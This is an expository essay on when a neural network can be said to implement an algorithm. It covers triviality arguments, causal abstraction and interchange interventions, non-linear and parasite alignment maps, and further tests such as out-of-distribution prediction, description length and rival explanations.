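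His first demand was that the match also hold in circumstances that didn't arise. If a cloud had covered the sun after the second moment, the rock might have stayed at 10.1 degrees, but the automaton would still have moved on to A. A record of what the rock did isn't enough to work out what the automaton's rules would have required of it if the morning had been cloudier.

This demand excludes the rock, but some other objects meet it. A good clock goes through the same readings in most circumstances, so anyone can label them A, B, A, B and get a match that holds across those circumstances. Chalmers showed that an object containing a clock and a dial could satisfy the demand for any automaton that takes no input. He therefore also required the match to hold part by part. The automaton's state must consist of several components, each component must have its own part of the physical system, and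 the parts must affect one another as the rules for the components specify. For the rock to add 5 and 7, one part of it would have to hold the 5 and another the 7, and changing the first part to 6 would have to change a third part from 12 to 13. An automaton with ten two-valued components has 1,024 combined states, and the parts must produce the right successor to each, which nobody expects a rock to do.

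Searle accepted that a tighter definition of computation, one that included causal requirements, might rule out the claim that a wall runs WordStar. He didn't think this would help his opponents, because he thought an observer would still have to treat the physical states as symbols. But most philosophers who wanted computation to explain something followed Chalmers, and hoped that causal and counterfactual requirements would be enough to make it informative to say that a system implements a computation.

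### Corresponding interventions with corresponding effects

Causal abstraction makes those demands exact. It compares two causal models, one that describes the physical system or network in detail and one that is the proposed algorithm. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from the values of others. An intervention on either model replaces a variable's rule with a chosen value.

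The same-or-different task is a small example. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. The algorithm has a variable B₁ for whether the first pair matches, a variable B₂ for whether the second pair matches, and an answer C, which is "yes" when B₁ and B₂ agree. Here is a small network that does the same task, simplified from one that Geiger and colleagues constructed by hand. Each object x is 0 or 1.

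d₁ = |x₁ − x₂|, d₂ = |x₃ − x₄|

y = |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂)

The network's answer is "yes" if y is zero or less. Nothing in the network is labelled "match", so we need a translation, τ. Under τ, B₁ is "match" when d₁ is 0, B₂ is "match" when d₂ is 0, and C is "yes" when y is zero or less.

Suppose the first pair differs and the second matches. Then d₁ = 1, d₂ = 0 and y = 0.01, so the answer is "no". If an experimenter sets d₁ to 0, y becomes 0 and the answer changes to "yes". Setting B₁ to "match" in the algorithm changes its answer to "yes" as well. Causal abstraction requires this agreement for every intervention in a specified set:

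τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the detailed model, here the network, and L_i is the same model after intervention i. Run gives the values of all the variables when the model has finished. H is the algorithm, and ω(i) is the intervention on the algorithm that corresponds to i. Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it.

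Trained networks are rarely this tidy. When researchers trained a network on the same-or-different task, they found no group of neurons that corresponded to B₁, but they did find B₁ after rotating the space of activations. For example, we can describe two neurons with the values 3 and 1 equally well by their sum, 4, and their difference, 2. An experimenter can change the sum to 10 and keep the difference the same by setting the neurons to 6 and 4. If the network stores B₁ in the sum, she would never find it by changing one neuron at a time.

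Under the definition most researchers use, an alignment map first recodes the network's activations without losing information, and the recoded variables must then match the algorithm's. In the usual test, called an interchange intervention, researchers take the recoded value of B₁ from a run on one input, insert it into a run on another, convert the result back to ordinary activations and let the network finish. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of these trials in which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

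### One circuit that counts as another

The freedom to recode is larger than it looks. In one circuit for the same-or-different task, gate D₁ checked the first pair but was idle, while gate D₂ took in all four objects and gave the answer. It seems clear that this circuit does not work by comparing two separate results.

Geiger and colleagues show how a change of variables makes it count as doing so. The change renames D₁ as B₁ and defines B₂ as whether D₁ and D₂ agree, treating "match" and "yes" as the same value.

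| D₁ (first pair) | D₂ (answer) | B₂, as redefined |
|---|---|---|
| match | yes | match |
| match | no | differ |
| differ | yes | differ |
| differ | no | match |

The redefined B₂ always correctly indicates whether the second pair matches. For example, if the first pair differs and the answer is "no", the second pair must match. The redefinition also preserves all the information in D₁ and D₂, because each combination of their values gives a different combination of B₁ and B₂.

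We now intervene on a case where the first pair differs, the second matches, and the answer is "no". We set B₁ to "match" and hold B₂ at "match". When we convert back to the circuit's own variables, D₁ becomes "match", and D₂ has to become "yes", since otherwise B₂ would have changed. The answer changes as the algorithm requires, but D₁ still has no effect on anything. The answer changed because the conversion computed the new answer and stored it in D₂.

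To make the intervention hold for all inputs, an experimenter has to replace the gate D₂ with one that looks only at the second pair. Geiger and colleagues note that interventions of this kind are well behaved. The experimenter can intervene on B₁ and B₂ in either order, and neither intervention disturbs the other. But these interventions bear no resemblance to the way the circuit ordinarily produces its answers.

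### The theorem and its assumptions

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, given five assumptions, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task if the alignment map can be any function that loses no information.

1. The possible inputs form a list, which may be endless. This holds for text and for digital images.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer keeps a complete record of the input.
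3. In every layer, for each possible answer, some pattern of activations makes the rest of the network give that answer, with no tie for first place.
4. The network is large enough. Each variable of the algorithm can have a neuron to itself, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
5. The network gives the correct answer to every input.

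These conditions are all plausible. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer, the design behind current language models, if its weights are still random and its activations are exact real numbers. Other networks can violate it, though the small ones in their experiments seemed not to. The third can fail in a language model whose last stage is too narrow for each word in its vocabulary to be the most likely one in some context, but earlier work found that this is rare.

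The proof builds the alignment map one layer at a time. It first recodes each pattern of activations so that every coordinate alone identifies the run that produced the pattern. This is possible because there are far more real numbers than runs to label. Any one coordinate is then enough to look up the input and calculate any variable of the algorithm from it.

Suppose that in run 37 the first pair differs and the second matches, and that in run 52 the first pair matches. An experimenter copies the coordinate for B₁ from run 52 into run 37, so the recoded state has the number 52 in one place and 37 everywhere else. No ordinary run produces this mixture, so the map can convert it back into any activations not already in use. The mixture combines a matching first pair from run 52 with a matching second pair from run 37, so the algorithm would answer "yes". The map is therefore defined to convert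 the mixture into a pattern that makes the network answer "yes" too. The third assumption guarantees that such a pattern exists. Because the network's answer must score strictly higher than any other, small changes to the pattern don't alter it, which leaves enough unused patterns for all the mixtures.

The proof assumes almost nothing about what the network does between input and output. As in the circuit with the idle gate, the map contains the algorithm's output for every intervention and returns it when that intervention is made. Sutter and colleagues themselves call the construction a form of extreme overfitting.

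Chalmers's two demands do not rule out this match. It holds even for interventions that nobody performs, as long as the inserted values come from some possible input, and each variable of the algorithm has a separate coordinate. Geiger and colleagues therefore describe the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's. Requiring the parts to be individual neurons, rather than recoded mixtures of neurons, would block the argument, but it would also rule out the rotation that revealed B₁ in the trained network.

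### Perfect scores from untrained networks

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn some. They compared maps that only select neurons, linear maps that rotate or reflect the space of activations, and non-linear maps made from small reversible neural networks.

Their first task was the same-or-different one, with each object given as four numbers. They trained networks with three layers of 16 neurons until the networks answered more than 99 per cent of questions correctly. With linear maps, the algorithm that checks both pairs matched the early layers well and the third layer much less well, which might suggest that the network compares the pairs early and has combined the results by the third layer. With non-linear maps, the algorithm matched every layer almost perfectly.

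Then they tried networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The most complex maps still reached over 80 per cent. As training went on, simpler and simpler maps were enough for a high score.

In the second task, a language model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and it answers with the other person's name. Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on models with 31 million to 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of language models that researchers use to study training.

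With random weights, models of every size scored 100 per cent. The largest model began to get the task right only after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers scored almost perfectly throughout training. Maps with one or two layers eventually reached almost perfect scores too. Linear maps came close only at the end of training, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

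Only the two larger models ever learned the task. The theorem assumes a network that gives correct answers, so it can't explain why the others scored well, but its proof suggests a reason. The proof uses the assumption of correct answers only for runs without interventions. In those runs, the activations pass through the map and back unchanged, so a wrong answer stays wrong. When an experimenter inserts a value from another run, the map can convert the new mixture into activations that produce the right answer, even if the network would never have found that answer itself. By the definition of causal abstraction, a model that fails the task doesn't implement an algorithm that solves it, because the two disagree even without an intervention. The smaller models' perfect scores are therefore false positives of the standard test.

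This is a bigger problem for researchers than the theorem alone. A network with random weights has not learned any procedure, so a test that gives it a perfect score can't distinguish it from a network that has. Untrained recurrent networks posed a similar problem for the coin-counting algorithm.

### Which maps to allow

The obvious remedy is to restrict the maps, for example to linear ones such as rotations. The map in the proof looks up the answer to each intervention separately, which a rotation can't do. There is also a reason to expect linear maps to find what a network uses. Each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so it can easily use any quantity that a weighted sum can recover. The Sokoban probes relied on this idea.

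Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear maps because, in Pythia, the linear scores followed the model's ability and the non-linear ones did not. They admit that they can't turn this intuition into an argument. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have computed part of the answer.

Allowing only linear maps could also cause researchers to miss real algorithms. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence in the vector's length. No linear map separates the two. They know of no case in which a large pretrained language model represents a variable of an algorithm non-linearly, but such models do arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. If researchers allow all maps, however,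 they will find the algorithm in every network. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and recommend deciding case by case.

Other philosophers would restrict what the variables may mean. Jerry Fodor's slogan was "no computation without representation". On this approach, a state implements B₁ only if it represents that the first pair matches, and something other than the mapping must determine whether it does. Shagrir's account of the eye-position circuit is an example, since the circuit's connections to the eye muscles tie its signals to the eyes before anyone proposes an algorithm.

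Such a tie is hard to find for a state deep inside a network. On many theories, an inner state gets its meaning from its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it does. But the researcher uses the mapping to identify that role, so if the mapping is loose, the meanings are too. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which a network treats one particular pair of different objects as if they matched, and gets the answer wrong. A rival algorithm with this one exception written into it fits the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the network made no mistake. To say that the network misrepresents the objects, we have to prefer the algorithm without the exception, which fits slightly worse. In the goldfish, the process that retunes the circuit gave us a reason to treat drift as an error. Something similar might be available while a network is still in training, when wrong answers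 change its weights. It is harder to see what would play that part once the weights are fixed.

Geiger and colleagues take a third course and accept the theorem. By Woodward's standard, even the strange maps seem to qualify as explanations, since they give complete control over the network in the algorithm's terms, and the proof can be used to achieve that control. So every network implements every algorithm for its task, but they distinguish the claim that a network implements an algorithm from the claim that the algorithm explains what the network does.

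They are right to separate the two claims, but they may concede too much about control. Whoever builds the map in the proof must already know the algorithm's answer to each intervention, because the map has to convert each mixture into activations that produce that answer. Seeing the network give the answer then teaches the builder nothing. Someone who tapes the correct results over a broken calculator's display controls the display in the same sense. By the standard this report has used, the algorithm explains nothing in such a case, since it can answer questions about what would happen under intervention only because someone built the answers into the map.

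It might be some comfort if the strange maps were impossible to find in practice. Geiger and colleagues say that Sutter's group found it strikingly difficult, and that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn them. This is true of one algorithm in the same-or-different task, which copies the first object into a variable and then works out the answer in a single step. Its accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map, no better than guessing. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small, since the hidden layers do seem to contain the first object. For the other algorithms, including the one for Juana and Kristi, they learned nearly perfect maps without much trouble. Practical difficulty therefore protects us from some false attributions and not from others. (The language maps did fail on names that they had not met in training, which matters for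 how to test an attribution.)

### Features made from two unrelated directions

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) later showed that even a map restricted to be linear can find a variable that the network doesn't use.

The argument begins with a thought experiment about English verbs. A competent language model continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". Some direction in its activations controls whether the verb is singular or plural. The thought experiment then adds one neuron to the model, which takes the value −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the enlarged model behaves exactly like the old one on every sentence.

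The hypothesis that this model chooses verbs by gender, giving "the man is" and "the woman are", is absurd. It should fail any reasonable test, because the only neuron we know to register gender affects nothing. But a linear map can make the hypothesis pass. If we let positive values on the number direction produce "are" and negative values produce "is", the map recodes number and gender as gender and a mixture, number − 1.5 × gender.

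| Run | Gender | Number | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man …" | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| "The woman …" | 1 | −1 | −2.5 |
| "The man …" with gender from "The woman …" | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The experimenter inserts the value for gender and leaves the mixture at 0.5. Gender rises by 2, so number must rise by 3 to keep the mixture the same, and the verb changes to "are". If she inserts the gender from another masculine sentence, nothing changes. The hypothesis passes every trial. This is the same trick as the idle gate, using only multiplication and addition.

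Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It reads from a direction that separates the inputs and writes to a direction that steers the output, linking two things that the model keeps apart. They prove that linear maps can always do this if the separation is clean enough. The multiplier, 1.5 in the table, must be large enough that a swap between the two groups pushes the output across its boundary, and small enough that a swap within one group doesn't change the output. For example, the gender values might vary between 0.9 and 1.1 in size, with every singular sentence at −1 on the number direction. If the verb is settled once the number value is beyond 0.4 in either direction, any multiplier between about 0.8 and 3 will work. A similar theorem, with stricter conditions, covers pure rotations.

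Real models have no added neurons, but they encode many facts about their inputs that a given task doesn't need. Sutter and colleagues looked for the absurd rule about gender in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. They used rotations followed by a linear change to just two of the rotated coordinates, and these maps made the subject's gender control the verb in most layers. Rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect.

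In another test, the noun in a short review determined its sentiment. Inserting the topic of "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" into "The concert was impressive and rewarding" was supposed to make the model call the concert review negative. Interventions of this kind raised the odds of the intended verdict over the other one by a factor of 37. None of the test's nouns or adjectives had appeared in training, so trying new words did not expose the fault.

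Nobody would seriously propose either rule, but researchers have seriously proposed a carry variable for the addition of two-digit numbers. To add 27 and 64, a pupil adds 7 and 4, writes down 1 and carries 1 to the tens. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, does such sums with 99 per cent accuracy, and a published benchmark suggests that it may use a carry variable. If so, replacing its carry for 27 + 64 with the "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. A search using rotations did not find a variable that does this, but one using the slightly more flexible maps found a variable that worked well.

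Three checks suggest that it is a parasite. When Sutter and colleagues plotted the two coordinates, one diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while the change in the answer depended on position along the other diagonal. By contrast, in ordinary subject-verb agreement, where the model does use the subject's number, the sentences lay inside the region that produced their own verb. They also erased the two coordinates, and accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent; erasing two random coordinates left it at 99.1. This is good evidence but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. By comparison, erasing the Sokoban agent's path channels had cut its success rate by more than half.

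In the last and most persuasive check, the researchers trained new maps to make the presence of a carry change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9. Every map succeeded in at least 96.6 per cent of trials, even though a real carry can only be worth ten. The method can find a carry worth seven just as easily, so we learn very little when it finds one worth ten.

Whether a feature is a parasite depends on whether the model keeps the two directions separate, and Sutter and colleagues give no general definition of this separation. For verbs, they can appeal to grammar, because gender doesn't affect whether a verb is singular or plural. They can't make the same argument for addition, because a carry does affect the tens digit, so their case there rests on the checks. In a similar, older dispute, Makelov and colleagues described interventions that exploit a direction the rest of the network does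 not use, and called them illusions. Wu and colleagues replied that a faithful description of an early layer may sometimes overlap with such a direction, so finding one does not by itself prove an illusion.

The linear reply still holds in a weaker form. Linear maps don't match every network to every algorithm, and pure rotations, the strictest kind, failed to find the carry. But linear maps also rule out some true hypotheses, and a high score from one no longer shows by itself that the network uses the variable. Exposing one parasite doesn't show that the proposed variable is missing, either. Llama may have a carry in a form that no rotation can isolate. Researchers would have to use more flexible maps to look for it, and those maps are also more able to find a carry that isn't there.

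## Tests of whether an attributed algorithm is informative

If the alignment map is flexible enough, researchers can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it, and even a simple map can pick out a variable that the network doesn't use. A high score on interchange interventions is therefore not enough to show that an algorithm explains what a network does. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed further tests. The algorithm should predict behaviour on new inputs, shorten the description of the network's behaviour, rely on variables that the network uses, and do better than rival descriptions. A mistaken attribution can still pass any one of these tests.

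### Prediction on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues argue that an algorithm explains a network's behaviour when it predicts what the network will do in cases that researchers didn't use to find the algorithm. For example, if arrows replace the faces in the same-or-different task, the algorithm will predict a network's answers only if pairs of arrows put the network into the same internal "match" and "differ" states as pairs of faces do.

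Geiger and colleagues expect a map to keep fitting on new inputs if the variable is native to the network, meaning that its encoding fits the way the network already works. A contrived map fits the activations from the old inputs, but nothing in the network makes it fit the activations from new ones. The flexible maps that found an algorithm in untrained language models failed in this way on names that were not in the maps' training data.

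There is also some reason to expect a real algorithm to generalise. Researchers usually propose short, general procedures, and Geiger and colleagues cite experiments in which people and neural networks both tend to learn solutions that compress their experience. Some networks gradually replace memorised answers with a general method, and they seem to become able to handle new cases at about the same time.

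*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea by testing whether a language model's internal variables can be used to identify which of its answers are wrong. Icard co-wrote both papers. The researchers mainly used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and gave it five kinds of task. In one, the model reads two bounds and a price and says whether the price lies between the bounds. The proposed algorithm checks separately whether the price is above the lower bound and below the upper one, and answers "yes" if both are true.

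After locating the variables with ordinary questions, Huang and colleagues changed details that shouldn't matter. When they replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, the model's accuracy fell from 96 to 91 per cent, and when they added typing errors it fell to 80 per cent. They then tried to pick out the wrong answers without looking at the right ones. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, has three steps:

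1. Take the value of an inner variable from the model's run on the new question.
2. Insert it into runs on several old questions that the model answered correctly.
3. Check how often the model then gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

Suppose a new question asks whether an item at 9 lira costs between 4 and 12 lira. The variable for the lower bound should have the value "high enough". The model has already correctly answered "no" when asked whether an item at $3 costs between $5 and $10. Inserting the lower-bound value from the lira run into the dollar run should change that answer to "yes". If the answer stays "no", the model probably failed to compute the value for lira, and its answer to the lira question is suspect.

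Huang and colleagues compared this method with the model's own confidence in its answer and with a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the activations at the end of the question. The scores below measure how often a method ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Each cell gives the score on familiar questions, then on changed ones, using the best version of the method.

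| Task | Change | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the price within the bounds? | another currency | 0.907 → 0.856 | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 |
| Who received the object? | names from another language | 0.999 → 0.997 | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 |
| Recalling facts | different examples in the prompt | 0.924 → 0.931 | 0.836 → 0.739 | 0.895 → 0.858 |
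| Multiple-choice questions | distracting text | 0.785 → 0.810 | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 |

In the first row, the probe was the better predictor with prices in dollars, so a test on dollars alone would have favoured it. When prices were in lira, it did little better than guessing. Across ten such changes, counterfactual simulation came first in eight, and its average score was 13.84 per cent higher than that of earlier methods.

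The results are weaker where the algorithm is vague. The multiple-choice questions range from international law to abstract algebra and share little except their format, and on the familiar ones the model's confidence predicted errors slightly better than the method did. The method predicts whether an answer is wrong, but not which wrong answer the model will give. Some variables in early layers had very high interchange intervention accuracy but predicted correct answers poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it answers correctly. They recommend choosing the location that predicts better when two locations for a variable score equally well under intervention.

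A false attribution passes a test on new inputs when those inputs share the property that made it work on the old ones. Sutter and colleagues built a parasite feature that made the topic of a review control its sentiment. This feature would probably still work on reviews with new vocabulary, because a direction that separates food reviews from entertainment reviews should also do so when the food words are new. A better test would change how the reviews express sentiment, so that the proposed algorithm and the accidental link lead to different answers.

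### Shorter descriptions

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a pattern really exists in some data if a description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule about their neighbours. Five "on" cells in the right arrangement form a glider, which changes shape and reappears one square away diagonally every four steps. Someone can find out where it will be after 400 steps by applying the rule to every cell 400 times, or by moving the glider 100 squares diagonally. The cells cause everything that happens, whichever method is used. The second method takes far less computation, but it fails if the glider runs into something.

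Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, builds on this idea. He defines a computational interpretation as a pair of translations, one from the states of a physical system to the states of an abstract machine, and one from the machine's inputs to interventions on the system. The system must also match what the machine would do under other conditions. Millhouse ranks rival interpretations by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Putnam's rock does badly by this standard even if we overlook its other faults, because the program has to list which temperature counts as which state, and the list grows with every step of the computation.

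Millhouse (2018), in *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations*, adds that implementation is a matter of degree and that we should judge an interpretation's length relative to the complexity of the machine. Otherwise the best interpretation would always be one that attributes a machine with a single state, since a very short program can assign that state to everything. An interpretation of 1,000 bits is short for a machine that takes 10,000 bits to describe, but for a 50-bit machine it is long enough to contain the whole machine many times over.

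The same paper answers an objection by Joslin, who thinks real computers break the rule. A computer with virtual memory can move a program's data from one physical location to another while the program runs, so a translation from hardware to program looks complicated even though the computer plainly runs the program. Millhouse replies that Joslin overstates the complexity. The translation can be kept short by using the computer's own record of where it has put the data instead of a separate list of every move.

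### The cost of the map

The same bookkeeping can be applied to a trained agent, with invented numbers. Suppose that researchers carry out 10,000 intervention trials on an agent with four possible actions. A plain table of the outcomes needs 2 bits for each trial, or 20,000 bits. An algorithm that takes 200 bits to write down gets 97 per cent of the outcomes right. To recover the complete record, we also have to list its 300 exceptions. Each entry has to identify one trial out of 10,000 and one of the three actions that the algorithm did not predict, so the list costs

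300 × (log₂ 10,000 + log₂ 3) ≈ 4,460 bits

The alignment map is part of the description too, because without it nobody can tell which change to the network counts as which change to the algorithm. The algorithm therefore beats the table only if the map costs less than

20,000 − 200 − 4,460 = 15,340 bits

A map consisting of one direction in a hidden state of 512 numbers takes 4,096 bits at 8 bits per number, which is short enough for the algorithm to be worth having. A non-linear map with 100,000 weights takes 800,000 bits, far more than the table.

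This test is good at exposing bloated maps but poor at exposing parasites, because a parasite feature needs only two directions, which would take 8,192 bits to specify here. Bloated maps can also pass if there is enough data. With ten million trials and the same accuracy, the bits saved in describing the record would offset a map of up to about 12.5 million bits. The record also depends on the map, since the experimenter used the map to choose which activations to insert. A map that builds in the right answers therefore produces a record that the algorithm describes very well.

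The threshold of 15,340 bits also depends on the code. Listing the exceptions one at a time wastes bits on their order, which doesn't matter. A code that identifies all 300 trials as a set needs only about 2,410 bits, including the actions, and raises the threshold to about 17,390. A better code for the table lowers the threshold. If the agent takes one action in 70 per cent of trials and each of the others in 10 per cent, the table shrinks to about 13,570 bits, and the threshold with the original list of exceptions is about 8,910. A map of 4,096 bits passes under all three thresholds, but a map of 12,000 bits fails under the lowest.

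Millhouse mentions a theorem that limits this dependence. Changing the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs, lengthens the shortest program by at most a constant, the length of a description of the old machine written for the new one. But this constant can exceed the numbers that matter here. If it were 20,000 bits, changing the language could reverse the verdict. Someone could design a language in which an enormous map is a single built-in command. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the language before they examine the network and by checking whether the verdict holds under a few reasonable alternatives.

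More basically, a short description may be no more likely than a long one to be right about new cases. Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, argues that simplicity is a property of a description's form, while generalisation depends on what the description does, so any link between them depends on how the form is interpreted. If he is right, a description's brevity can't replace a test on new inputs.

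### Whether the network uses the variable

Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for saying that an internal state represents something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use that information to perform the task, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. Probes test the first condition. Intervening through an alignment map is supposed to test the second, but the map can create a connection that the network never uses in ordinary runs.

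One remedy is to predict exactly which errors the network should make if it lost the variable. In two-digit addition, 45 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits add up to ten or more and so require a carry. If a model relies on a carry variable and an experimenter fixes it at "no carry", about 45 per cent of the model's answers should be exactly ten too low and the rest should stay correct. A general loss of accuracy would be much less convincing, because damaging a part that the model uses for everything would also cause one. Erasing the proposed carry in Llama did almost no damage, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

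The model's ordinary mistakes provide another test, without any need to damage the model. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a model with 99.1 per cent accuracy would get about 73 of the sums wrong. If the model uses a carry variable, then when it makes a mistake such as answering 81 to 27 + 64, that variable should usually contain the wrong value, and inserting the right one should correct the answer. This also tests the third condition, because the wrong value would explain the error. A parasite should fail the test, because its value follows the digits in the question and doesn't affect ordinary answers.

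Experimenters can also check whether an intervention leaves the network in a state that it reaches without intervention. Sutter and colleagues describe work by Grant's group on "divergent representations", directions that become active only when someone intervenes. Some of these are harmless, but others activate pathways that ordinary inputs never do. However, an intervention can also put the network into an ordinary state that it would never have reached from that input. In the example with verbs, the network processes "The man" but ends up in a state suitable for a plural subject. Plural subjects are common, so the check would not detect this parasite.

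The strongest evidence that a network uses a variable comes from tracing how later parts of the network read it. Researchers could do this for the Sokoban agent, whose weights extend a route from one square to the next. Richmond makes a similar point about brains. A neuroscientist might propose that the strengths of the connections between neurons correspond to terms in her model of memory. Whether this is a good mapping depends on whether those strengths play a large part in memory. Some researchers dispute that they do, and a closer fit to the data would not settle the question.

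### Rival descriptions of the same data

Beating a lookup table is a low standard, because almost any regularity in an agent's behaviour makes some description shorter than a list. The test is more demanding if the algorithm is also compared with a different algorithm and a set of dynamical equations. In the example with 10,000 trials, suppose four descriptions perform as follows, before adding the length of any map.

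| Description | Its own length | Trials it gets wrong | Bits for exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of outcomes | 20,000 | 0% | 0 | 20,000 |
| Short algorithm | 200 | 3% | 4,460 | 4,660 |
| Longer algorithm | 300 | 1.5% | 2,230 | 2,530 |
| Dynamical equations | 2,000 | 1% | 1,490 | 3,490 |

The longer algorithm describes the trials in fewer total bits than the shorter one if their maps are the same length. But the equations might need no map, if their variables are quantities that the experimenters measured directly. The equations would then need fewer total bits than the longer algorithm if its map took more than 960 bits. A dynamicist could therefore show that the algorithm was not the best description of those trials. This would not show that the algorithm was false, since the equations and the algorithm can both be accurate, as with Beer's agent that compares the sizes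 of two objects.

Researchers can make such a comparison too easy for the algorithm they favour by picking a weak rival. One safeguard is to give the rival more adjustable parameters, as Aguado and López-Moliner did when they tested a predictive model of catching against one that uses only visual variables. They also looked for a situation where the two models would make different errors, which is often more informative than comparing how well they fit ordinary behaviour.

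Errors in addition could help distinguish between two possible algorithms. Suppose one adds digit by digit and carries, while the other estimates the total roughly, works out the last digit separately, and picks the nearest number with that ending. For 27 + 64, a rough estimate of 85 would lead the second algorithm to answer 81, which is also the result of forgetting the carry. But for 22 + 15, a rough estimate of 31 would lead it to answer 27 instead of 37. Forgetting a carry can't explain that error, because 22 + 15 has no carry. If a model often gives answers that are ten too low for sums without a carry, the rough estimate is the better explanation.

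Rival algorithms may also differ in speed. Richmond observes that computer scientists already know how many steps many procedures take and how that number changes with the size of the input. Someone who attributes one of these procedures to a brain or a network can therefore predict how long the system will take. The Sokoban agent, for example, needed more time for longer corridors.

A less familiar test is whether the algorithm helps us predict the effects of further training, which Geiger and colleagues include among the things a good explanation should do. Suppose a network has learned to predict coins of every bias, and is then trained briefly on 2,000 episodes of ten tosses with coins that mostly land tails. Under the prior that Mikulik and colleagues used for such coins, only about 23 of these episodes will contain exactly seven heads, so most of the 120 possible sequences with seven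 heads will not come up. If the network looks up its answer for each sequence, its predictions should change only for the sequences that did come up. If it calculates its answer from a count of heads and tails, the probability of heads it predicts after seven heads in ten tosses should move from 8/12 towards 8/16 for all 120 sequences.

This prediction assumes that training adjusts the calculation as a whole, and a network that stores sequences might still share some weights among them. Geiger and colleagues accept that explaining further learning requires some account of how the system learns, not just the algorithm it currently carries out.

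### Prediction without causation

A critic can object that predicting an agent's behaviour is not enough to explain it. Some weather models forecast well without modelling the processes that cause the weather, and Searle required an explanation to cite a real cause.

The objection holds for prediction from observation alone. The probe in the study by Huang and colleagues predicted correct answers well for dollars but failed for lira, as we would expect of a correlate that happened to hold in familiar cases. Some correlates, though, might hold in every new case researchers think to try. So the algorithm must also predict what happens when someone changes the variable, and the variable must affect the agent's behavior in ordinary runs.

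Causal influence alone does not make an attributed algorithm informative either. Huang and colleagues found variables in early layers that could control the model's answers but were little help in predicting when those answers would be wrong. An explanation of the model's mistakes has to include something that differs between its successes and its failures.

### Explanations that depend on the question

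Geiger and colleagues say that good explanations suit the goals, limitations and background knowledge of the people who use them. Someone predicting which way the Sokoban agent will push a box needs to know about routes, while an engineer trying to reduce the same network's electricity use needs to know about its arithmetic. If explanations depend on the user in this way, Searle could reply that the algorithm exists only for the person who asks.

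*Computation in Context* (2024) argues that a system implements a computation only relative to a way of labelling its states, but that once we fix the labels, there is little reason to think the claim that it implements one is trivial. It also argues that we can have good reasons to choose one set of labels over another. Similarly, in tests on networks, a researcher chooses the question, the variables and the code, but not whether the agent pushes the box left after she changes a variable. Her freedom is a problem mainly when she adjusts the labels after seeing the results, which the most flexible alignment maps allow.

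Even with this answer, two researchers who both fix their labels in advance may prefer different algorithms for the same agent because they value accuracy and brevity differently. Dennett thought there may sometimes be no further fact about which of two such descriptions is correct.

### Several algorithms that pass together

Many explanations may well pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks and searched them exhaustively. One network, with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. XOR can be computed in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, then whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true.

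Méloux and colleagues started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that might implement each one. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. In a second search, they started from the network, deleting parts of it and keeping every circuit that could still compute XOR alone. They could interpret the neurons in each of these 85 circuits as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average, for a total of 45,543 interpretations.

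Larger networks made the problem worse. As the width of the two inner layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow these down enough, because none was clearly the simplest. Méloux and colleagues question whether we should dismiss an entirely different algorithm because it uses one more neuron.

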